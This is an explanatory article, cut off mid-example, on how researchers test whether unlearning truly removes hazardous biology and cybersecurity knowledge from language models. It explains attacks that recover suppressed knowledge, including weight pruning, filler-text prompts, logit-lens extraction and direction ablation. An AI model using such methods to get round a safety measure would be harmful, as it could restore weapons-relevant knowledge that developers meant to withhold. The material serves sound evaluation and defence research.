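# Probing and fine-tuning compared as tests of unlearned language models

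## What unlearning does to a language model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. There are several reasons to do this to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the deletion of their data, authors and publishers object to models that reproduce their books, and a model trained on enough virology might help somebody make a biological weapon. A developer can't delete the unwanted facts directly, because what a model learns from its training text is spread over billions of numbers. Unlearning methods therefore train the model a little further, with an objective designed to degrade the unwanted knowledge.

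It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. The simplest check is to ask the model questions, but a model that fails to answer them correctly may still contain the answers. Researchers can look for this remaining knowledge in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, either by training a small classifier on them (a linear probe) or by passing them early through the model's own output layer (the logit lens). They can also intervene by subtracting a chosen component from the activations (direction ablation), or by briefly training the model again to see whether the knowledge comes back (a fine-tuning attack). These tests can give different results on the same unlearned model, and explaining why requires knowing what unlearning did to it.

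### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes the probability of every possible next token. It does this using its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every text. A model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion weights. The intermediate numbers that a model computes from a text to reach its prediction are called activations, and they change with the text.

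The computing happens in a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a running vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. Each layer computes a further vector from it, and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result on. That running vector is the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1},\ \text{earlier tokens}).$$

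After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer adds reaches every later layer unless something cancels it. One large unwanted vector added early can disrupt the computation in all later layers, and subtracting that vector may restore it. A model produces activations only for the particular text it is processing, so its weights can store a fact that doesn't show in any activation a tester records.

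### Forget set, retain set and the retrained model

An unlearning method needs a forget set of texts whose content the model should lose and a retain set of texts whose content it should keep. In a copyright case the forget set can be the books themselves, but for dangerous knowledge it is only a sample. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used biology papers from the PubMed archive and pages from the code-hosting site GitHub to represent hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They hoped that the loss would spread from those texts to the whole subject.

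The classical standard for unlearning, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) state it in *Negative Preference Optimization*, is that the unlearned model should behave like one trained from scratch on only $D \setminus D_{\text{forget}}$, where $D$ is the original training data and $D_{\text{forget}}$ is the part to forget. Retraining the model this way would meet the standard perfectly, but almost nobody can afford the computing. Meta's Llama-2-7B took over 184,000 GPU-hours to train.

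When researchers do use this standard, it is usually in an artificial setting. Zhang and colleagues worked with TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A model learns about the authors in a short fine-tuning run, so repeating the run without some of them takes little compute and provides a true retrained model for comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran a statistical test on the outputs of the retrained and unlearned models, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Such a result means only that the test did not detect a difference between the models, which is weaker than showing that they are alike.

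Retraining a model without hazardous biology is not feasible, because the forget set contains only a sample of the subject and it is unclear which of the trillions of tokens in the training corpus would have to be left out.

### Removal and suppression

The standard has a more basic problem, at least as people apply it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that people normally compare only the outputs of the unlearned model with those of a retrained one. Language models memorise a great deal, and a model's weights may still hold knowledge that its answers don't show but that someone could find a way to extract.

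A model's outputs can look the same whether unlearning has removed knowledge from the weights or only suppressed it, leaving it in the weights but keeping it from reaching the output. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts is a clear example of suppression. It puts a detector in front of a language model and adds noise to any prompt the detector flags. The method scores very well on hazardous-knowledge benchmarks, but Łucki and colleagues refuse to call it unlearning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and amounts to a filter.

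They instead propose, as a working criterion, that unlearning has failed for safety purposes if even one method can recover a substantial part of the lost accuracy, either without changing the weights or by changing them with training data that carries little or no information about the lost subject. The restriction on training data is needed because anyone can teach a model virology by training it on virology, and that would show nothing about what it held before.

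A single successful recovery establishes that the knowledge was suppressed, but a failed recovery doesn't establish that it was removed, because the next test might succeed. This is why the sensitivity of each test matters so much.

### RMU: scrambling the activations

Li and colleagues developed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) for unlearning hazardous knowledge, and most comparisons between tests include it. RMU computes its loss from the activations at one chosen intermediate layer $\ell$, not from the model's outputs as ordinary training does.

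The procedure starts with two copies of the original model, one frozen and one trainable. It draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, with every entry positive, and keeps that vector fixed for the whole run. When a forget-set text goes through the trainable copy, the loss penalises the distance between each token's activation and a scaled-up version of $\mathbf{u}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{train}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]$$

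Here $M_{\text{train}}(t)$ is the trainable copy's activation for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $c$ sets how large the target is. A retain-set text goes through both copies, and the loss penalises any difference between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{train}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

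Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ weights the retain loss. To remove both biology and cybersecurity, Li and colleagues alternated updates between the two subjects. They used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also prepared retain sets closer to the two subjects, but RMU worked better when the retain texts were clearly different from the forget texts, because similar texts let the model relearn what it was supposed to lose.

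If the forget loss reached zero, every token of every hazardous text would have the same vector at layer $\ell$, and later layers could not use that vector to tell one virus from another. Real runs don't reach zero, but they move toward it. Li and colleagues explain somewhat differently why the method works. They say that making the activations very large in an early layer leaves the later layers unable to process them. The scale can matter in its own right. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that scales each text's target in proportion to the size of the original activation.

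RMU changes very little of the model, applying its loss only at layer $\ell$ and updating only layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes this as a small window of MLP layers, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The weights above layer $\ell$ are unchanged, so any facts about pathogens stored there remain. Li and colleagues themselves acknowledged this difficulty, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

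Łucki and colleagues found that RMU is very sensitive to keywords and acts more or less like a switch. Once a hazardous term appears in the prompt, RMU distorts the activations of that term and all later tokens, and the model writes gibberish.

### NPO: gradient ascent with a brake

The obvious way to unlearn a text is to run training backwards. Ordinary training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, in small steps that make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent steps the other way and makes the forget-set answers less probable. Written as a loss to minimise, with $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, it is

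$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely, and it pushes just as hard on answers the model has already lost as on those it still gives. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. Forgetting improves briefly, then the model loses all general ability and produces nonsense. One can stop training early, but they found that the right moment varied unpredictably from case to case.

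Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is their repair. It compares the current probability of the unwanted answer with the probability that the original model gave it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The 1 inside the logarithm does the work. As the ratio falls to zero the loss falls to zero as well, and stops there. If one deletes the 1, what remains is the gradient-ascent loss again, up to a constant and a factor of two. The connection is easiest to see in the gradients, because NPO's gradient for each example is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight

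$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{original}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W = 1$, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less probable, $W$ shrinks and that example contributes less to each update. Zhang and colleagues proved for logistic regression, a simple classifier, that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a steady rate, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

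The constant $\beta$ controls how soon NPO reduces an answer's weight in training as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at a hundredth of its original probability has a weight of about 0.02, so it has little further effect on training. Łucki and colleagues settled on $\beta = 0.05$, where the same answer still has a weight of about 0.89. Their NPO therefore stays close to gradient ascent for a good while, which fits the theory that NPO becomes exactly gradient ascent as $\beta$ goes to zero.

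The brake was not enough by itself for a subject as broad as biology. In pilot runs with plain NPO, Łucki and colleagues saw their models diverge and lose general ability, so they used the version with a retain loss, which rewards the model for predicting retain-set text as before:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

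with $\alpha = 0.5$. Zhang and colleagues had already recommended this combination. On TOFU it improved the forgetting as well as the retention, up to a point, which surprised them. Their guess is that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while the NPO term changes the facts that fill them.

Unlike RMU, NPO acts on the output, and its loss does not confine the change to a few layers. As *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes, NPO also does not specify what the model should answer instead. Łucki and colleagues used a GPT-4-family model to turn the hazardous papers into four-option questions, about 10,000 for each collection of texts, and gave NPO the correct option as the answer to suppress. RMU was trained on running text rather than questions. An NPO model may therefore do badly on a multiple-choice test partly because its training penalized correct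 answers in that format.

NPO is a simplified form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method of safety training. DPO takes a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Łucki and colleagues trained a DPO model as their baseline. For each hazardous question, the preferred answer was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected answer was the correct option.

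### WHP: training on generic continuations

The oldest model in these comparisons is "Who's Harry Potter" (WHP), a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned to forget J. K. Rowling's books (*Who's Harry Potter?*, 2023). They considered reversing the loss, as gradient ascent does, and gave two reasons against it. First, most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If a character says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", a reversed loss damages the model's knowledge of how people introduce themselves. Second, where the plot does matter, making one answer less likely tends to make a related one more likely, so a model that stops naming Ron as Harry's best friend will name Hermione instead.

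They wanted to replace each token with the word that a model ignorant of the books would have predicted. No such model exists, so they approximated one in two ways.

"Who's Harry Potter?" describes one way to approximate the predictions of a model that never read the books, which starts by training the original model on them further. This training made three passes over the books and some synthetic discussions of them, about 3.1 million tokens together. The resulting "reinforced model" brings up Harry Potter with little prompting. For example, it continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, though nothing in the prompt mentions the books. The tokens whose logits rose in this extra training are the ones specific to Harry Potter, so subtracting the rise from the original logits should leave generic predictions.

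On its own, this worked poorly. It had no effect on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are", apparently because the original model was already so sure of the answer that further training could hardly raise its confidence.

The other approximation is a dictionary. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 passages from the books and had it list the peculiar expressions with a bland substitute for each: "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". That made about 1,500 entries. They swapped these into the text, ran the original model on the translated passage and recorded what it predicted next. The final recipe combines the two:

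$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}\right)$$

$v_{\text{translated}}$ holds the original model's logits on the translated passage, and $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ holds the reinforced model's logits on the real passage. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so only increases in the logits affect the result. The value of $\alpha$ was 5. At each position, the token with the highest value in $v_{\text{generic}}$ becomes the training target.

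The fine-tuning then pairs the books' original text, as input, with these generic targets. In one passage, after a sentence that names Hermione and Ron, the target for "Harry" is "Jack" and the target for "wands" is "gaze". Eldan and Russinovich counted only the first appearance of each dictionary entry in a passage, because otherwise the model learns sentences in which Harry introduces himself as Jon. Roughly 150 training steps, or about one GPU-hour, were enough. Using the dictionary without the reinforced model could reduce the Familiarity score, their measure of how much of the books shows in the model's completions, by just as much, but it lowered general benchmark scores more.

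Eldan and Russinovich considered suppression, though not under that name. They rejected giving the token "Harry" the internal vector of "Jon", because anyone could swap the names back and recover the plot. They wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. But their loss depends only on next-token predictions, so a model could reduce it either by losing the link or by keeping it and learning to avoid using it whenever the books come up. NPO's loss doesn't distinguish between these outcomes either, and Łucki and colleagues suspect that any fine-tuning on outputs alone tends towards the second.

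### WMDP, MMLU and the recovery fraction

The common scale for comparing tests of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The benchmark deliberately leaves out the most dangerous material and covers its precursors and related topics instead. To check that this proxy works, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. They found that accuracy on these was about the same as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

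The evaluator takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what the model would write on its own. A model that would refuse or produce gibberish still gets a score, so this scoring method already detects some of the crudest suppression.

A low score is a good result only if the model still works, so researchers also test it on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge covering 57 tasks. This pairing is now common. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) tests a different kind of method, but it measures forgetting on the same 1,273 biology questions and retention on part of MMLU.

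RMU looked very good on these tests. Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions but only from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU. None of the three earlier methods they tried brought biology below 43.8%, and each lowered MMLU by about seven points or more. RMU's damage to MMLU was concentrated in subjects close to the target, virology and computer security, where scores dropped sharply.

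Łucki and colleagues evaluated the published RMU model again and trained NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr-7B themselves. Their starting figures differ slightly from those of Li and colleagues, and the later comparisons build on them:

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | Biology points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 64.4% | 58.1% | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 57.1% | 34.5 |
| NPO with retain loss | 29.5% | 52.1% | 34.9 |
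| DPO refusal training | 27.9% | 49.7% | 36.5 |

Judged by the biology column alone, the refusal-trained model appears to have forgotten the most, although refusal training isn't designed to remove knowledge. All three scores are slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,273 questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so luck doesn't easily explain the excess. But a model that favours one letter can score a few points above or below 25% if the correct answers are unevenly distributed among the letters, so the excess is not good evidence of leftover knowledge.

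When some test then raises the score, the natural measure is the share of the lost accuracy that came back. This is the recovery fraction:

$$R = \frac{\text{score after the test} - \text{unlearned score}}{\text{original score} - \text{unlearned score}}$$

Łucki and colleagues pruned the RMU model by setting to zero the 0.9% of its weights that seemed responsible for the bad answers, and its accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.9% to 54.0%. The model had lost 64.4 − 29.9 = 34.5 points in unlearning and regained 54.0 − 29.9 = 24.1 of them, so $R = 24.1/34.5$, or about 70%. $R$ subtracts the unlearned model's 29.9% because that score is little better than guessing. Without the subtraction, the model would score 54.0/64.4, or 84%, after pruning, but it would already score 46% before pruning.

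The fraction $R$ is more sensitive to noise when its denominator, the drop in score from unlearning, is small. Li and colleagues report that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, a loss of 15.8 points. One point of noise in the score after a test therefore shifts $R$ by about six percentage points, compared with three for biology. Łucki and colleagues found their cybersecurity results volatile for this reason and gave the biology results more prominence.

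## Reading activations with linear probes and the logit lens

To use a linear probe or the logit lens, a tester runs the benchmark questions through the unlearned model, saves the residual stream at some layer, and tries to work out the correct answers from the saved vectors. If this succeeds on questions that the model gets wrong, the knowledge survived at least as far as that layer. The tester has to train the probe on labelled examples, but the lens needs no training, and neither test changes the model.

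### Training a linear probe

A probe needs questions with known answers. For each question the tester records one vector $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$, usually at the last token of the prompt. That token's vector can draw on the whole question and all the options, and the model is about to produce its answer there. The probe then computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(A h_\ell + b),$$

where the matrix $A$ has one row for each possible answer and $b$ has one number for each. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used this form to predict parts of speech. For a WMDP question $A$ would have four rows, one for each letter. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the correct letters get high probability, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Testers normally train a separate probe for each layer to see where the answer appears.

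A linear probe has to be scored on questions held out of its training, because its accuracy on the training questions doesn't show whether the activations contain the answers. In a 7B model such as Zephyr, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a probe that predicts one of four answer letters has about 16,000 adjustable weights, and WMDP has only 1,273 biology questions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. Holding out 40% of the biology questions leaves about 500 for scoring, which gives a standard error of roughly two percentage points near the chance level of 25%. A probe that scores 28% therefore can't be distinguished from guessing.

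Researchers also use the word "probe" for classifiers trained on other inputs. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put a filter in front of an unchanged model and trained their probe on the model's output logits. This suits their threat model, in which users may see the logits but never the weights. The logits are a linear function of the last layer's normalised activations, so a linear probe on the whole vocabulary's logits is about as powerful as one on the last layer. But it doesn't test the middle layers, where an answer might appear before later layers suppress it. So two papers can both report that "probing failed" after running quite different tests.

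### Probing without labels

A supervised probe is trained on the correct answers, so some of its accuracy may come from them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The tester writes out each yes-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and records an activation for each version. The two activations differ in an uninteresting way, because the texts end in different words. To remove this difference, the tester subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and does the same for "No". A linear probe followed by a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, then gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true.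 Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right)^2 + \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2\right].$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. The probe's answer to a question is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$.

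The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the predictions both ways and kept the better score, so even a useless probe scores slightly above 50%.

The CCS experiments used activations from the last token of the last layer, with 60% of each of ten datasets for training and the rest for testing. Averaged over five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a supervised linear probe. In one experiment, which resembles the situation after unlearning, putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the misleading prompt had changed the answers without making the activations less informative.

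A failure of CCS is harder to interpret. On GPT-J, the only model in the set built like today's chatbots, CCS reached 61.7% and the supervised probe reached 78.1%, so CCS missed a good deal of the information in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that once the subtraction has removed the most prominent difference between the two versions, CCS tends to find the next most prominent one, which need not be the truth of the statement.

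### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix, $W_U$, to the vector from an earlier layer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, write it as

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell),$$

where LayerNorm is the model's own final normalisation step. Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, this amounts to switching off all the layers after $\ell$ and asking for an answer straight away.

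For a multiple-choice question, the tester needs only four of the resulting logits. Suppose that after layer 20 the letters A, B, C and D have logits of 2.1, 3.4, 1.0 and 2.9. The answer at layer 20 is B, even if some unrelated word has a higher logit. Repeating this for every question and layer produces a curve of accuracy against depth. The tester needs to compare the unlearned model's curve with the original model's, because early layers usually score near chance even in an intact model.

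Halawi and colleagues found cases in which a model's last layers made its answers worse. They gave models classification tasks preceded by examples with wrong labels, which the models tended to imitate. On average over 14 datasets, GPT-J scored 37.4% with all its layers and 47.7% with everything after layer 16 switched off. When the examples had correct labels, stopping early lowered the score by only about 1.5 points. So a model's middle layers can favour a better answer than the one it finally gives. An unlearning method that suppresses answers in the late layers should produce the same pattern.

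### Why a good lens score implies a good probe

The lens is really a linear probe that nobody trained. In Llama and Mistral models (Zephyr is a Mistral model), the final normalisation divides the vector by one positive number and multiplies each entry by a fixed gain. The division scales all four letters' logits equally, so it can't change which is highest. If $w_k$ is the row of $W_U$ for letter $k$ and $g$ holds the gains, the lens therefore picks the letter with the largest

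$$(w_k \odot g) \cdot h_\ell,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A probe whose four rows are $w_k \odot g$, with $b = 0$, gives the same answer to every question. If the lens scores 50% at some layer, a linear probe that scores 50% there must exist, though a trained one might miss it if the tester has few labelled questions.

A probe can also find an answer that the logit lens misses. A middle layer might represent "the second option is right" along a direction that later layers have yet to turn into the letter B. A probe can learn that direction from labels, but the lens only measures the directions that the output matrix uses for letters. Halawi and colleagues consider a high lens score more meaningful than a high probe score because those directions determine the model's output. It is easy to find some linear rule that decodes an answer when the vectors have thousands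 of dimensions.

The tuned lens is a compromise between linear probes and the logit lens. It uses one translation matrix per layer, trained on ordinary text, and then applies the output matrix. This corrects for the difference between layers without using labels from the task.

### False positives, and knowledge that neither test can find

If a probe answers 45% of held-out biology questions correctly on an unlearned model, the activations may contain knowledge of biology, but the probe may also have learned a surface cue, such as the correct option being the longest. A more flexible probe can more easily learn the task itself rather than decode knowledge already in the activations.

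Hewitt and Liang measured this second danger with control tasks. They gave every English word a random part-of-speech tag, the same tag wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. These tags have no linguistic basis, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. Their linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network could also detect information that isn't encoded linearly, but its success would be much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

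Selectivity also matters when comparing layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. A small rise in probe accuracy at one layer of an unlearned model could have a similar cause and not reflect retained knowledge.

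Some researchers dispute the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags fixed to words are nothing like natural language and favour a probe that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags and so looked unselective, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Still, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did and treats a low value as inconclusive, which seems right.

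The word-by-word version doesn't carry over to WMDP, because words recur between training and test sentences but each WMDP question occurs only once. If a tester assigned random letters to questions, any probe would get about 25% on the held-out ones, however much it relied on shortcuts. A useful control has to target the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has an example from another problem. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the correct answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on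 a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The equivalent for WMDP would be to shuffle the correct letters among questions whose longest option has the same letter.

No control helps with the opposite error, concluding that a fact is gone when the model still has it. Both tests use the activations from one input, so they can't find a fact that the model didn't retrieve while processing that input. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, for example, adds noise to a flagged question's token embeddings before they reach the first layer. If the corruption works as intended, probes at every layer will fail, even though the model would still answer the question if the embeddings were left uncorrupted.

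### Reading "deleted" facts out of GPT-J

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, applied the logit lens to models that had supposedly lost individual facts. They used model editing, which alters a few weight matrices to change a model's answer to one prompt. The ROME method changes a single matrix, in layer 6 of GPT-J, and MEMIT spreads the change over layers 5 to 7. Patil and colleagues drew 587 facts from the CounterFact dataset and 454 from zsRE, keeping only facts that GPT-J knew and could state in one token. They deleted one fact at a time, and in the standard version they did this by training the model to answer "dummy".

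Patil and colleagues' main attack, head projection, collects the four most probable tokens under the lens at each of layers 17 to 21. It succeeds if the deleted answer is among those 20 candidates. A second attack, probability delta, collects the tokens whose lens probability rises most from one layer to the next, because a deleted answer often became prominent in the middle layers and then disappeared. They chose the layers for both attacks using a separate set of 100 facts. A third attack samples five answers to each of four paraphrases of the prompt, without using activations.

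They also tried other ways of deleting. Fact erasure minimises the probability of the old answer. The head projection defence pushes that answer out of the top tokens under the lens, and the maximum-entropy defence makes the lens's predictions as close to uniform as possible. With ROME on CounterFact, the attacks recovered these shares of the deleted facts:

| How the fact was deleted | Head projection | Probability delta | Paraphrases |
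|---|---|---|---|
| "Dummy" answer | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Fact erasure | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Head projection defence | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Maximum-entropy defence | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |

All four edits had worked if judged by the output alone, each achieving over 99% of the possible change in probability. The logit lens still revealed more than a third of the facts after the standard edit, and 89% with MEMIT on zsRE.

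Allowing twenty candidates is generous, though, because when the answer is a country, a list of twenty likely countries will often include it even if the model never knew the fact. The experiment has no comparable figure for a model that never knew the facts. The single-guess result is more convincing, since probability delta still got 18% of the facts right.

The last row of the table matters most for unlearning. Training against the lens reduced the success rate of both lens attacks to about 2%, but paraphrasing still recovered 28% of the facts. The gap was wider on Llama-2-7B, where the maximum-entropy defence kept the lens attacks below 5% while paraphrases recovered 53%, although ROME also did more damage to neighbouring facts in that model. A tester using only the lens would have concluded that these facts were gone. RMU's loss doesn't involve the lens, but it scrambles the activations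 that the lens and probes read, so a negative result from either on an RMU model may also miss knowledge that remains.

### Outputs, logits and probes on eight unlearning methods

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of measurement on WMDP biology. The study tested eight unlearning techniques on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. The techniques included RMU, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which aims to withstand later fine-tuning, and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which works mainly on the model's output probabilities. Jang and colleagues reworded or translated the questions, or put irrelevant text in front of them. They then scored the answer the model wrote and, separately, whichever of the four answer letters had the highest logit.

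Comparing these two scores tests for a shallow kind of suppression, in which the model still ranks the right letter first but writes something else. The unlearned RMU version of Zephyr-7B gave a valid letter on under 40% of the ordinary questions. It scored 14% when all other answers were counted as wrong, and 30% when scored by its letter logits. Guessing explains most of that difference, because on questions where RMU wrote something other than a letter, the logits were right 25% of the time, which is chance. The two scores mostly agreed across models and prompts, and Jang and colleagues conclude that the unlearned models' badly formatted answers weren't masking knowledge.

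One RMU result fits that conclusion less well. When the model did give a letter, it was right about 39% of the time, which over some 470 questions is too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck. The 30% average therefore hides a group of questions on which the model retains some knowledge, perhaps because they contain fewer of the hazardous terms that trigger RMU's distortion.

ELM gave valid letters over 90% of the time and also scored about 30%. Adding one filler text unrelated to biology raised that to 57%, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr-7B. This is a recovery fraction of about 74%, based on the letter logits. Other filler texts raised ELM's score to about 40%. No changed prompt raised the score of RMU on Zephyr above roughly 34%.

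Jang and colleagues also trained linear probes on the residual stream at each layer, but only for the Zephyr models. On RMU the probes recovered nothing meaningful, with or without the filler. On ELM the filler text that raised the model's score also led to high probe accuracy, although the weights were unchanged. Probing ELM only on the standard benchmark questions would therefore have underestimated how much knowledge it retained, a limitation that Embedding-Corrupted Prompts illustrates in theory. Jang and colleagues don't describe how they trained the probes and report no control task, but surface cues in the questions can't easily explain a rise in accuracy caused by adding the same irrelevant text to all of them.

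Jang and colleagues judged RMU and TAR robust and ELM not. The verdict on ELM is secure, because one successful prompt is enough to show that a model isn't robust. They tested TAR only with prompts and letter logits, not probes. TAR also lowered general ability on a 100-question version of MMLU, so they allow that some of its robustness may be damage to the model. RMU passed the probes as well, but Łucki and colleagues had already recovered most of the same model's lost biology accuracy by pruning it.

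## Removing a direction from the activations

RMU pushes the activations of hazardous text towards one fixed vector, so another test, called direction ablation, is to remove that vector from the activations and ask the questions again. Like a probe, this needs access to the model's internals, because the tester has to record activations and then alter them while the model runs. But the score comes from the model's own answers, as in an ordinary benchmark run. The tester doesn't have to find out how the model encodes an answer, because the later layers decode it once the interfering vector is removed.

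### From two averages to one vector

The tester starts with activations from two sources. With access to the original model, they can run the same forget-set prompts through the original and the unlearned model. Without it, they can run the unlearned model on forget-set prompts and on harmless ones. At a chosen layer and token position they average the activations from each source and subtract one average from the other. This difference in means, divided by its own length, gives the direction:

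$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{h}_{\text{unlearned}} - \bar{h}_{\text{original}}, \qquad \mathbf{r} = \frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert}$$

Then, while the unlearned model answers questions, the tester replaces each activation $h$ by

$$h' = h - (\mathbf{r} \cdot h)\,\mathbf{r}.$$

The number $\mathbf{r} \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $\mathbf{r}$, and after the replacement it is zero.

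Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. For two forget-set questions, the original model produces (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). Unlearning adds (6, 8) to both, so the unlearned model produces (7, 10) and (9, 8), which average (8, 9). The difference in means is (6, 8), its length is 10, and $\mathbf{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). For the first question $\mathbf{r} \cdot h$ = 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 10 = 12.2, so

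$$h' = (7, 10) - 12.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.32,\ 0.24).$$

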